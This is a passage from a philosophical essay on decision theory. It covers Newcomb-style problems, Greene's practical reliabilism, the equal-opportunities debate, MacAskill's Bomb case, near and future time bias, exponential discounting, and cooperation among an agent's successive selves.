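Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each choice and copied the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding, Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is in a simulation.

On this belief, three policies are acceptable to her by causal reasoning. She can cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is the best plan and is worth about 2.19. She can defect outright, which is worth about 2.08. She can also cooperate with probability about 0.36, which is the worst plan and is worth about 1.68. The worst plan is acceptable because the slope of expected value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. She could pick the policy with the highest value in advance, but she would then be relying on the earlier standpoint, which her beliefs about where she is were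 supposed to make unnecessary.

How far the method extends depends on F:

| Method | Condition on F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | A polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | Every best plan satisfies her |
| Closer and closer approximations by simulation | Continuous, with no sudden jumps | Some policies that satisfy her in the approximations approach the best plans |
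| Simulation of small changes only | Differentiable, with a definite slope everywhere | Every best plan satisfies her |
| Generalized generalized thirding | Differentiable | Every best plan satisfies her |

The last method uses no simulations. The agent gives each party whose conduct depends on hers a weight ρ, which measures how strongly that conduct responds to small changes in her policy. Her credence that she is at a point where that party acts is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times that point occurs. She assumes only that her act changes the chances of what the party does, not that the party does exactly what she does.

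In the second version of the example, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and F involves a square root, so no exact simulation can reproduce it. The best plan is to cooperate for certain. With weights of 0.8 for herself and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice, Dorothea should be 1/6 confident that she is herself and 5/6 confident that she is at one of Theodora's choices. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is at one of Theodora's choices, it raises the chance of the outcome that is worth 3 more to her by 0.2. Cooperating is therefore better by

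5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

and the plan satisfies her.

The method fails when F jumps, as it would if a predictor filled the box for someone certain to take one box but not for someone with the slightest chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best plan satisfy a causal agent. Under a reasonable rule, as they define it, an agent who may have an exact copy gives some credence to being that copy and thinks that each of her acts makes the copy more likely to do the same. She also gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. They show that the method can also fail if the other party's choices don't vary independently, for instance if Theodora tosses one coin and uses the result both times.

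A causal theorist might not want the result even where the method succeeds. Cooper and colleagues value advance plans evidentially, by what the agent's policy indicates about everyone else's conduct. They point out that a causal agent whose predictor relies on her DNA will still plan to take both boxes if she makes her plan at any time after birth, leaving aside doubts about whether she is simulated. The best plan by their standard is to take only one box. The beliefs they propose would therefore make her present choice agree with an evidential agent's plan rather than her own.

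## Is success a fair test between these rules?

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up much richer than people who take both. This challenge to causal decision theorists is usually called "Why ain'cha rich?", the name David Lewis gave it in 1981. Evidential theorists can't press it very far, since evidential agents do as badly as causal ones once the box is open. But someone who would pay the driver, or would leave the $1,000 with the million in plain view, can raise it against both causal and evidential theorists. If people who follow earlier plans end up better off, that looks like a good reason to think they are deciding correctly.

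### What does the predictor reward?

Gibbard and Harper answered that if a good predictor pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis gave much the same answer. Their reply is often shortened to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality, which Greene thinks is false. The predictor fills the box if he expects the agent to take it alone, however she reaches that choice. A causal agent with a strong superstition about transparent boxes would get the million too. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making the more modest claim that the predictor rewards a particular choice and that this choice is irrational. He thinks they should accept that rational agents end up worse off, without suggesting that the predictor penalizes them for being rational.

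Greene finds that hard to accept. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but it seems odd that their rationality could too. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, and one regularly does better, it is natural to conclude that she makes better decisions.

To make this precise, he compares a decision theorist to a researcher testing a drug, who varies one thing and sees what difference it makes. The experiments take place only in thought, and their results follow from the description of the case. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what we vary and what we hold fixed:

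| What we vary | What happens to the prediction | Best with the box shut | Best with the box open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, to find its effects | We hold it fixed | Take both | Take both |
| The act, to find what goes with it | It varies with the act while she can't see the contents | Take one | Take both |
| The decision theory the agent follows | It varies with the theory | Take one | Take one |

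Causal theorists run the experiment in the top row, evidential theorists run the one in the middle, and Greene runs the one at the bottom. He still asks only about causes and effects, but he asks about the effects of following a theory. On his account, he and an ordinary causal theorist disagree about what to test.

### Practical reliabilism

Greene holds that a decision rule is rational if it reliably produces what the agent values, given her beliefs. He calls this practical reliabilism, after the view in epistemology that we should judge a way of forming beliefs by how well it leads to true ones. He contrasts it with the usual method in decision theory, deriving a theory from principles that seem self-evident. One such principle is that an agent should consider only what her act will bring about from now on. A reliabilist first finds out which rule works best, then accepts whatever principles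 it requires.

Suppose a friend at a gambling table asks why he should make the bet with the highest expected winnings. Greene thinks it would be strange to reply that any other bet would be incoherent. A better answer is that people who maximize expected winnings tend to win more.

He also appeals to Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if their answers match. The standard principles of game theory favour neither answer, so players who relied on them would choose at random and win half the time. Most real people say "heads" and do better. Schelling concluded that the best available rule for matching is rational, whatever its rationale. But if a player expects most people to say "heads", saying it is also her best choice by her present beliefs. The example therefore shows that a successful rule can come before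 its justification, but not that success should outweigh what looks best now, because the two don't conflict here.

The test has to exclude differences between people that have nothing to do with how they decide, most obviously differences in the accuracy of their beliefs. A careful gambler can lose everything at a table she doesn't know is rigged. Greene therefore evaluates a rule in the world as the agent believes it to be. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, he supposes that the agent's probabilities match the real chances and works out the rule's average results.

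He excludes differences in ability by comparing an agent with herself. We hold her and her circumstances fixed and ask what would happen if she made different decisions. A rule against smoking gets no credit just because people without the cancer-causing lesion tend to follow it, since following it doesn't prevent the lesion. He excludes luck by counting what a rule tends to produce instead of what it happens to produce once, since the hitchhiker who would pay may still meet a driver who misjudges her.

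Greene uses this test to adapt an idea of Gauthier's. One rule weakly dominates another "in operation" if its followers do better in some environments and no worse in any. A rule could agree with ordinary maximizing everywhere except in Hume's harvest, where it requires the farmer to return his neighbour's help. Its followers would get their corn in and otherwise do as well as ordinary maximizers. This seems to make it a better rule, although nobody would think it a satisfying theory.

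### Worlds built to punish good rules

One might object that no rule can be reliable everywhere, because we can always imagine a demon who punishes its followers. Greene considers how such a demon might ruin followers of his own rule, inceptive maximization, which tells an agent to carry out the plan that was best from the beginning.

The demon could deceive the farmers, but that would only show that good rules fail when people have false beliefs. He could strike down every farmer who returns his neighbour's help. A farmer who knew this would see that returning the help was no longer part of the best plan, and would stay at home. The same happens if the demon strikes down farmers who *would* return the help, since that also changes which plan is best.

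Finally, the demon might punish people just for following the rule, whatever it leads them to do. Their decisions don't cause the punishment, so it isn't evidence that they decide badly. Greene compares the punishment to killing everyone with red hair, and says we wouldn't blame a flu treatment if someone poisoned all the patients who received it.

This lets him exclude the demon and still count Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on what the agent will choose. It doesn't guarantee that one rule will do best in all the remaining cases, and in his later paper he suspects that none does. A causal theorist can also ask why the predictor should count if the demon doesn't. When the agent reaches the boxes, she can't change what the predictor has done, just as she can't change the natural colour of her hair. Greene replies that he counts all the decisions she has made, will make or would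 make. While the hitchhiker is still in the desert, that includes the decision she would make at home. Defenders of present-privileged rules deny that what she would have done matters once she is safe.

### Better off by whose measure?

*You're Not One "You"* makes this point with its coin toss, where being willing to pay is worth 50 cents to the agent beforehand but costs her a dollar after tails. If we say payers do better because they gain 50 cents on average, we have already taken the standpoint of the self before the toss, and nobody disputes that paying is best from that standpoint. The post adds that an evidential theorist would argue just as circularly if she defended refusing as best for an agent who has seen tails.

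Counting money doesn't get us out of the circle, because the result depends on whom we count. Suppose a thousand people who would pay play the game, along with a thousand who wouldn't. About 500 of the payers see heads and win $2 each, and about 500 see tails and lose $1 each. If we count everyone who enters the game, which is the earlier self's measure, the payers gain about $500 in total and the refusers gain nothing. If we count only the people who see tails and are asked to pay, which is the later self's measure, the payers lose about $500 and the refusers lose nothing. Repeating the game would make both totals more certain, but it wouldn't show which to use.

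Caspar Oesterheld had made a related point about causal and evidential theory in an earlier post, *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* Each theory has its own account of what an agent can expect from an act. One-boxers win if we score agents by average winnings and let the contents of the box vary with their choices, but that score assumes evidential theory. Comparing only agents whose boxes have the same contents always puts two-boxers $1,000 ahead, but it assumes causal theory.

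Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report that he later published himself, describes a case in which it matters even more whom we count. A man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make him miserable. He suspects that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following that theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under the theory, he should therefore have the child. Among living people in his position, those who follow functional theory are miserable, while those who follow causal theory are not. A functional theorist will want to count the people who would otherwise never have been born, but a causal theorist has no reason to agree.

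Greene's reply doesn't rely on any self's preferences. He wants a concept of rationality that helps us explain and predict what happens. People who would keep the driver's money tend to get left in deserts, and anyone can observe this, whatever their view of what those people ought to do. He expects that people, given enough time and varied enough circumstances, will move towards rules that spare them such results, and he would call this progress towards greater rationality.

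The prediction is plausible, and a defender of present-privileged rules needn't dispute it. She accepts that it is useful to be known as someone who will pay, and she would recommend a drug or an education that turned people into such a person. But she denies that this makes it rational to pay after getting home. Greene can explain why a habit spreads, but he needs a further reason to call every act that comes from it rational.

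Greene takes the position of an engineer designing a robot whose program anyone can read. Where others can predict what the robot will do, one that carries out good plans will succeed, and one that always does what is best at the time will fail. Greene thinks it natural to call the robot that carries out its plans more rational. But the engineer chooses the program before anyone predicts what the robot will do, so she occupies the earlier standpoint herself. Her preference doesn't show that a robot which already has what it wants should still give something up for it.

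The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no well-defined fact about which theory is better, and that arguing about it is like arguing about the best programming language. The circularity doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It shows that average winnings can't settle which standpoint to use, but there could still be another reason to prefer one.

### Wells and equal opportunities

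Wells develops another reply that causal theorists can give to the argument from riches. People can do well because they have good opportunities or because they make good decisions. A two-boxer whose opaque box is empty could have left with at most $1,000, and she did. A one-boxer whose opaque box is full could have left with $1,001,000 but took only $1,000,000. On this view, one-boxers are richer because they were offered more money, even though they didn't take all of it.

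This reply depends on what counts as an opportunity. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, compares the two-boxer to a man in one of Harry Frankfurt's examples. The man makes the expected choice on his own, but someone would have stopped him if he had been about to choose differently. Philosophers who use these examples usually say that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get more.

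Wells tries to design a fairer test, the Newcomb Coin Toss. Whether the predictor's light is on or off, evidential agents pay $3,000 for a box they could take for free, and causal agents never pay. Both kinds of agent are equally likely to find the $6,000 cheque in the box rather than the $4,000 bill, so Wells says the difference in their results must come from their decisions.

With a perfect predictor, we can work out how often each kind of agent sees the light on, and how she does on average:

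| | When the light is on | When the light is off | Over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 | +$3,000 (1/4 of cases) | −$3,667 (3/4 of cases) | −$2,000 |
| Takes it free | +$2,667 (3/4 of cases) | −$4,000 (1/4 of cases) | +$1,000 |

Among agents who see the light on, those who pay do better, and the same is true among those who see it off. Yet payers do $3,000 worse overall, because they see the light off much more often. We can therefore say that evidential agents win if we judge by their situation after they see whether the light is on, but lose if we judge by their situation beforehand.

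Wells has a good reason to prefer the overall figures. In each column, the payers' boxes are better on average than the others', whereas over all cases the two groups' boxes are equally good. But requiring equally good boxes means holding fixed what the agent can't affect, which is how a causal theorist judges an act. An evidential theorist who rejects that standard in Newcomb's problem has no obvious reason to accept it here.

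Ahmed disputes the result more directly in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which his main claim is true. According to Ahmed, Wells's example could be read as four different problems, and evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each.

Even if Wells is right, he hasn't shown that present-privileged rules do better than earlier-privileged ones. An evidential agent who kept to the plan she favoured before the light appeared would take the box for free and do as well as a causal agent.

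### A good policy and a visible bomb

If success from an earlier standpoint is what matters, an agent may have to carry out a good plan even when it only harms her. Greene accepts a mild version of this in arguing against Gauthier's later view that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Greene imagines a predictor who considers whether the agent would refuse $1,000 both if she finds $1,000,000 in the other box and if she finds it empty. If he expects her to refuse in both cases, he tosses a coin and puts the million in the box if it lands heads. Otherwise he leaves the box empty.

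With a perfect predictor, someone who would always refuse the $1,000 gets $500,000 on average. Someone who follows Gauthier's later view would take the $1,000 on finding the other box empty, so there is no coin toss and she gets only $1,000. But half of those who would always refuse find the other box empty, refuse the $1,000, and get nothing.

William MacAskill's 2019 critique of functional decision theory describes a case with higher stakes, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because he expected her to take Right. If he had expected her to take Left, he would have put nothing in it. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

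Suppose he was predicting what she would do if she saw a bomb. If her policy is to take Left even then, she loses nothing unless he makes a mistake, in which case she dies, whereas a policy of taking Right costs her $100 for certain. So Left is the better policy unless death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Functional theorists accept that she should take Left for this reason, even though she can see the bomb and could save her life by paying $100.

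Parfit had described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island, and one of them gets the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. He always carries out his threats. The other man frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and the first man can detect this change. Then the first man forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. If the other man refuses, he will die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who would refuse, but that refusing is still irrational.

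Greene suspects that our horror at such endings distorts our judgment. Discussing whether the shepherd should hand over the lamb after the flock is safe, Broome says he could make the act nastier for anyone not yet convinced that it is wrong. Greene takes this as a sign that much of the example's persuasiveness comes from emotion. He thinks that when we consider the question in general terms, we find it more plausible that being rational shouldn't be a handicap.

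This can't be the whole explanation, because a nastier act is usually worse for the agent as well. If only the consequences from now on matter, then greater harm to the agent is a stronger reason not to act, and our intuitions should get stronger too. The case of the two empty-handed refusals involves nothing horrifying, and many people will still think it foolish to leave the $1,000.

It isn't even clear that Greene's own test favours taking Left. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene starts the test when the agent can adopt a decision theory. He says that the theory she follows can't affect a prediction made before she was born, and that a test that counts such a prediction really evaluates whatever produced her. If MacAskill's predictor died before her birth, adopting a theory that takes Left does nothing to keep the bomb out of the box. But in *Rationality and Success*, Greene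 prefers to evaluate plans from the beginning of everything, and judged from that point, planning to take Left does help. So anyone who tests rules by their results must first decide when the test begins.

### Comparisons that no standpoint disputes

Some sequences of choices are worse by any measure, but decision theorists disagree about whether these include every dominated sequence. A sequence is dominated if some alternative would have done better in every state of the world. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is dominated in this sense, and evidential theorists still do it. Some defenders of two-boxing also reject the dominance argument for it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, present counterexamples to the causal principle of dominance and defend two-boxing by a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

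We can avoid this dispute by comparing only sequences of choices where the worst result of one is better than the best result of the other. Then it doesn't matter how the agent's choices are connected with the state of the world, or when we take the average. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example always loses $0.20 by cancelling the sale, and would never lose anything by refusing to cancel it and then buying nothing. In Newcomb Insurance, taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was right always pays $25, while taking one box and betting that he was wrong always pays $75. Every self who wants more money prefers the $75, whether before, between or after the choices.

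The hitchhiker's case doesn't pass this test. Either of her plans may leave her in the desert, and if the driver rescues her, she ends up $1,000 better off by keeping the money than by paying. In the coin toss, a payer may win $2 or lose $1, and a refuser gets nothing either way. To say which plan is better in these cases, a theorist has to give some possibilities more weight than others, and the selves before and after the news disagree about the weights.

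We also can't infer from a sure loss which self should have deferred to the other. The buyer avoids her loss if she does on Tuesday what she would have planned on Monday. But an evidential agent also avoids it, because she judges for herself on Tuesday that neither box is worth a dollar.

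## Does caring equally about all times settle which self should decide?

Some disagreements between an agent's selves come from impatience. On Monday a man plans to save part of Friday's wages, but on Friday he would rather spend them all. If he cared equally about every part of his life, the arrival of Friday would give him no reason to change his mind. If equal concern also ended the other disagreements, nobody would have to say whether the earlier or the later self should decide.

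### Near bias and future bias

Other things being equal, a near-biased person wants her pleasures sooner and her pains later, and a future-biased person wants her pleasures in the future and her pains in the past. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, describes a filmgoer with both biases. He buys poor seats for opening night instead of better ones a week later, and he leaves the cinema a little sad because the film is now in his past.

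Both biases concern time itself. A woman who prefers dinner tonight to a voucher for next year may only be worried that the restaurant will close, and nobody objects to discounting for uncertainty. Podgorski also sets aside the wish for a life that gets better as it goes on, since a person with that wish wants their life to have a certain shape.

Economists represent near bias with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a good according to how far off it is. Greene gives the two usual formulas:

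Exponential: V(now) = V(t) / (1 + D)^i

Hyperbolic: V(now) = V(t) / (1 + D × i)

Here V(t) is what the good will be worth when it arrives, i is the number of years until then, and D is the yearly discount rate.

Greene borrows an example from George Ainslie in which someone would rather have $200 in nine years than $100 in six, but would rather have $100 now than $200 in three years. Let value equal dollars, and suppose that we ask four people to choose between the same two payments today and again in six years, when the first falls due:

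| | Today: $100 in six years | Today: $200 in nine years | In six years: $100 at once | In six years: $200 after three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 50% a year | $25.00 | $36.36 | $100 | $80.00 |
| Exponential, 50% a year | $8.78 | $5.20 | $100 | $59.26 |
| Exponential, 20% a year | $33.49 | $38.76 | $100 | $115.74 |
| No discounting | $100 | $200 | $100 | $200 |

Only the hyperbolic discounter changes her mind. For an exponential discounter with a 50% annual rate, waiting three more years divides a good's value by 3.375, whenever those years begin. For the hyperbolic discounter, the same wait divides it by 2.5 if it starts now, but by only 1.375 if it starts in six years. She switches from preferring the $200 to preferring the $100 when the $100 is a year away and both are worth $66.67 to her. Before then, she would pay a broker a little to exchange a claim to the $100 for a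 claim to the $200, and afterwards she would pay him to exchange it back.

### Which biases are irrational?

Economists usually criticize preferences only for being inconsistent with one another, so they don't object to the man who takes $100 over $200 at both times. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, recounts that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential formula in 1937, denied that it showed how people ought to choose. In 1955 Robert Strotz proved that only exponential discounting guarantees that someone who keeps reconsidering her plan will still prefer it. Economists came to regard this consistency as a requirement of reason, and any constant discount rate satisfies it, however high.

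Many philosophers think near bias is irrational even when it is consistent. Greene quotes Henry Sidgwick's view that we should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, unless the present good is more certain. John Rawls agreed that rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of a life, though he too allowed for uncertainty and for changes in what a person can enjoy. But most philosophers who condemn near bias accept future bias, and some think reason requires it. Chris Heathwood, for example, sees no reason to care about a pain that is over.

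Greene rejects both biases. On his view, a rational person values a past pleasure as much as an equal future one, and would prefer one hour of pain tomorrow to two hours of pain yesterday.

Thomas Nagel argued against giving one's own interests special weight by comparing differences between people to differences in time. If it is arbitrary for me to disregard a toothache because it will come next year, it may be just as arbitrary to disregard one because it is yours. Parfit didn't endorse Nagel's conclusion, but he argued at length that it is hard to justify neutrality between times without also justifying neutrality between persons.

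Greene answers with an idea of David Brink's. Someone who gives up a small pleasure now for a larger one later gets compensation, while someone who gives it up for a stranger often gets nothing back. Near-biased people therefore make their own lives worse. Greene mentions the children in Walter Mischel's experiments who ate one marshmallow at once instead of waiting for two. (That example is less clear than it looks. Callender notes elsewhere that the children didn't know how long they would have to wait, so it may often have been sensible to take the one.)

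The appeal to compensation assumes that the person who makes the sacrifice also enjoys the reward. Hedden thinks the relation between a person's selves has no special importance for rationality. Anyone who agrees can object that the self who goes without the first marshmallow never eats the second. So a theorist who treats selves as separate deciders can't use compensation to explain why each self should care equally about the person's other selves but not about strangers.

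### An extra minute of pain

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that future bias can lead people to act against their own interests. The bias can seem harmless, even if odd, because we can trade benefits in the near future for benefits in the distant future, but we can't trade either for benefits in the past.

He begins with a case much like one of Parfit's. On Monday a hospital patient learns that she will have either a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful two-hour operation on Thursday. Either way, she will forget the operation for several days. On Monday she hopes for the shorter one. On Wednesday she wakes up not knowing whether she has had her operation, and she hopes that she had the longer one yesterday. Most people share this preference, but on Wednesday she cannot act on it.

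Dougherty gives it an effect by adding an aversion to risk. Suppose the patient will always accept some small increase in her expected pain to narrow the gap between the best and worst outcomes. She is now equally likely to have an early course of surgery, with four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or a late course, with three hours on Thursday.

1. On Monday, her total pain will be either five hours or three. A doctor offers her a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes in the early course and lengthens it by 31 in the late one. The pill halves the gap to an hour and adds one minute to her expected pain. Dougherty stipulates that she is willing to pay this price, so she takes the pill.
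2. On Wednesday she ignores any pain that is already past. She therefore faces 31 minutes of pain if she is having the early course, and three hours and 31 minutes if she is having the late one. A second pill lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes in the early course and shortens it by 30 in the late one. This reduces the gap from three hours to two without changing her expected pain, so she takes it too.
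3. The two pills together give her an extra minute of pain whichever course she has.

| Change in pain | First pill | Second pill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | −29 minutes | +30 minutes | +1 minute |
| Late course | +31 minutes | −30 minutes | +1 minute |

She can see all this in advance and still take both pills. On each day, she prefers to take the pill on offer whether or not she takes the other, although she would always rather take neither than both. Dougherty points out that her Monday and Wednesday selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

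A patient without future bias would escape by refusing the second pill. On Wednesday she would still count Tuesday's pain, so after the first pill her total pain would be either four hours and 31 minutes or three hours and 31 minutes. She would refuse the second pill because it would widen the gap between the two possible totals from one hour to two.

Dougherty considers whether the patient is merely unlucky that she cannot bind herself. He replies that we could then excuse someone with circular preferences between ice creams too. He also contrasts her with a person whose politics change with age and who no longer endorses his old preferences. The future-biased patient, however, thinks on both days that each day's preference is right for that day. Dougherty tentatively concludes that future bias is irrational.

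Greene agrees with the conclusion but doubts this argument for it. In the standard theory, people are averse to financial risk because an extra dollar matters less to them the more they have. But two units of experienced pain are exactly twice as bad as one, so he sees no similar reason for the patient to give up anything for insurance.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, a 2023 reply, objects more broadly that a combination of preferences may be irrational even if none of them is irrational alone, as with circular preferences between foods. The patient could avoid her loss by giving up her aversion to risk, since she would then refuse the first pill. Dougherty's case therefore shows that she must give up one of her preferences, but showing that it should be future bias takes another argument.

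### A dinner to look forward to

Greene offers such an argument, which he later developed with Meghan Sullivan. It relies on the principle that it is irrational for an agent to choose an option she is certain she will regret when she has another she is certain she will never regret. Regret here just means preferring to have chosen differently.

Suppose Jack wins a free dinner, which he can have on any night this week and would enjoy equally on each. He has no near bias and picks Monday. On Tuesday he wishes the dinner were still to come, so he regrets his choice. He can avoid regret only by choosing the last possible night, and if the offer never expires, he may put off the dinner forever.

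Billy, who cares nothing for past pleasures, can have ten cookies now or a morsel of cookie later. If he eats the ten, he will soon wish he had the morsel to look forward to. If he waits for the morsel, he will never wish he had chosen the ten, because they would already be in the past. The principle therefore tells him to wait. Greene grants that Billy could avoid this result if past pleasures lost their value for him gradually, but Jack would still put off his dinner.

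A defender of future bias can reject the principle because it lets a self who will exist briefly after the tenth cookie overrule the self who is choosing now. Under a present-privileged rule, Billy can foresee his regret, give it no authority and eat the ten cookies. The argument against future bias therefore already depends on an assumption about which selves deserve a say.

### Exponential discounting from neutrality

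Callender derives the economists' rule from a principle he calls temporal neutrality. This is surprising because someone who discounts at a constant rate cares more about what comes sooner.

He starts from a gap in the usual case for exponential discounting. Suppose that a woman says today that she prefers $100 now to $200 in three years, and $200 in nine years to $100 in six. She has stated two preferences on one day and reversed neither. In six years she may still want to wait for the $200, and then nobody can exploit her. To say what is missing, Callender uses three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy:

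| Condition | What we move | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Both payments, by the same amount | How she ranks them today |
| Consistency | Only the day on which she judges | How she ranks the same dated payments |
| Invariance | Both payments and the day on which she judges, by the same amount | How she ranks them |

Any two of these conditions imply the third. Callender bases Consistency on "tensed" neutrality, the view that it shouldn't matter whether something is past, present or future. He bases Invariance on "tenseless" neutrality, the view that it shouldn't matter on what date something happens.

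Suppose that today she is equally happy with $100 now or $150 in three years. By Invariance, in six years she will be equally happy with $100 at once or $150 three years later. By Consistency, she is therefore equally happy today with $100 in six years or $150 in nine. This is Stationarity, which, together with four standard axioms about preference, implies that she discounts exponentially.

"Neutrality" here means that her comparisons don't change merely because the present has moved on, or because everything has moved along the calendar together. She can be neutral in this sense and still give later goods less weight, because both conditions allow the delay between two payments to matter. The man who discounts at 50% therefore passes, although he prefers $100 now to $200 in three years, which is just what Sidgwick condemned. The derivation requires only that her ranking stay the same over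 time. This is weaker than tensed neutrality read literally, which would seem to forbid any discounting for distance from the present.

To rule out discounting altogether, Callender proposes Strict Temporal Neutrality, a condition under which delivery times don't matter. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a longer draft, gives the example of someone who prefers a red car to a blue one, and who must still prefer the red car if it would arrive in a hundred years and the blue one at once. Callender's formula for the condition compares only goods that arrive on the same date, so an exponential discounter at any rate could satisfy it. Only the verbal explanation excludes exponential discounters. The draft adds that anyone who wants a discount rate of zero will probably have to give up the economists' view that a single preference can't be irrational.

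Callender doesn't claim that his derivation shows how people ought to discount. He had made a similar argument in a 2021 article, *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, and then rejected it. He doubts that the threat of exploitation proves much. Suppose one person values a good at 1 now, 0.5 after one period and 0.25 after two, and another person gives the same values except for 0.24 after two periods. Only the first discounts exponentially, but the second will lose money only if someone who knows about the difference offers her the right trades.

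Callender also thinks it is often reasonable to break the conditions. We would find it strange if a man bought a bright orange car only because he had wanted one ten years earlier, so a person's rankings may sensibly change over time. The date matters too, because people age and expect to die. Callender once drove a car so unreliable that he never filled its tank. A neutralist will say he was discounting for the car's short life and not for time itself, but Callender doubts we can separate the two cleanly in a human life.

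Exponential discounters can change their minds too. Someone with a steep discount rate may spend a fortune on one weekend and regret it on Monday, when the pleasure is past and the bills are due. If he applied the exponential formula to the past as well, he would care more about pleasures the longer ago they happened, which hardly anyone does.

In his reply, *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene accepts that people may discount non-exponentially if discounting for time is permissible at all. But he holds that the right discount rate is zero.

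### What equal concern leaves open

Suppose that Greene is right, and that a rational agent gives equal weight to every moment of her life, past ones included. We can see what this changes by writing out the value of an option:

Value = Σ P(L) × Σ D(t) × u(L, t)

Here L is a way her whole life might go, P(L) is the probability of that life if she takes the option, u(L, t) is how good the life is at time t, and D(t) is the weight she gives to that time. If she cares equally about all times, D(t) is 1 for every t. All her selves will then prefer the $200, and her Wednesday self will refuse the second pill.

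But the selves can still disagree about the other terms. The Russian nobleman can care equally about himself at twenty and at sixty and still rank the same lives differently at the two ages, because his politics have changed, which changes u.

For the hitchhiker, P changes. At midnight her chance of rescue depended on whether she would pay, but once she is home it is 100% whether or not she pays. So even if she counts every moment equally, she prefers to keep the money.

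She can refuse to pay without neglecting the self who waited in the desert. She gives full weight to everything that happened to her that night, including the cold and the relief of seeing the car stop, and refusing to pay won't change any of it. Equal concern requires her to count the goods and harms of that night, but not to do what she wanted then. Similarly, in the coin toss, an agent who has seen tails can care equally about every moment of the life she has and still give no weight to the life she would have had on heads.

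So Greene can't use neutrality between times to show that she should pay, and the principle about regret that he used against future bias even seems to favor keeping the money. On her doorstep, she can be certain that she would regret paying and would never regret keeping it.

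## Can a time-neutral rule be justified by its benefit to all of one's selves?

The hitchhiker's midnight and morning selves disagree about paying the driver, and a time-neutral rule can't favor either one on the basis of when she exists. But the rule might be justified by its general benefit. The stronger claim is that every one of an agent's selves would fare better if all of them followed it. Each would then have the same reason to welcome the rule, and nobody would have to decide which self was in charge. The weaker claim is that the selves would fare better taken together, even if some of them lost.

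Philosophers often use the Prisoner's Dilemma to defend cooperation between people in this way. A person can also face such a dilemma alone, as Dougherty's patient did with her two pills. Parfit pointed out that someone who always does what best serves his aims at the time may serve them worse, at every one of those times, than if he had acted differently. George Ainslie explains willpower as a kind of cooperation between successive selves, each of whom is tempted to make an exception for today.

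### Ten days of indulgence

As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that a woman can indulge herself on each of ten days. Indulging is worth +4 to her on the day and −5 on the day after. Each of her selves counts today in full, gives half weight to everything later, and leaves out the past, which she can't change. Indulging is therefore worth

4 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5

to each self, whatever the others do. If all ten indulge, the first self gets 4 today, a net loss of 1 on each of the next nine days, and a final loss of 5 on the eleventh:

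4 + 0.5 × (−9 − 5) = −3

The tenth self suffers for yesterday's indulgence, enjoys her own, and will suffer for it tomorrow:

−5 + 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −3.5

If they all abstain, each gets 0.

| | All indulge | All abstain | Only she indulges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | −3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Fifth self | −6 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Tenth self | −3.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

So every self does better if all abstain than if all indulge, but each would do better still by indulging while the others abstain. The rule is especially hard to justify to the tenth self. She benefits from it because yesterday's self abstained and spared her a loss of 5. But if the earlier selves have kept the rule, she already has everything it can give her, and she gains 1.5 by breaking it. She has good reason to be glad that they abstained, but that doesn't by itself give her a reason to abstain.

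An early self might hope that her restraint will encourage later selves to abstain. On Ainslie's account, people resist temptation by treating today's choice as a test case for many later ones. Each later day of abstinence is worth 0.5 to today's self, so abstaining is worthwhile for her if it prevents indulgence on more than three later days. The seventh self has only three days after her own, so she can at best break even, and the last three selves can only lose by abstaining. If these four selves will all indulge anyway, the sixth has nobody to encourage, so she indulges too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self. The woman may escape this if she never knows which day will be the last, just as a smoker doesn't know which cigarettes will be her last.

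Whether the rule benefits every self also depends on the number of days. With n days, general indulgence is worth 2 − n/2 to the first self. Over four days this is zero, so she gains nothing from the rule, and over three days the rule leaves her 0.5 worse off. The rule is still better in total, because each indulgence leaves the woman 1 worse off when she counts all days equally. A rule can therefore benefit an agent overall without benefiting each of her selves.

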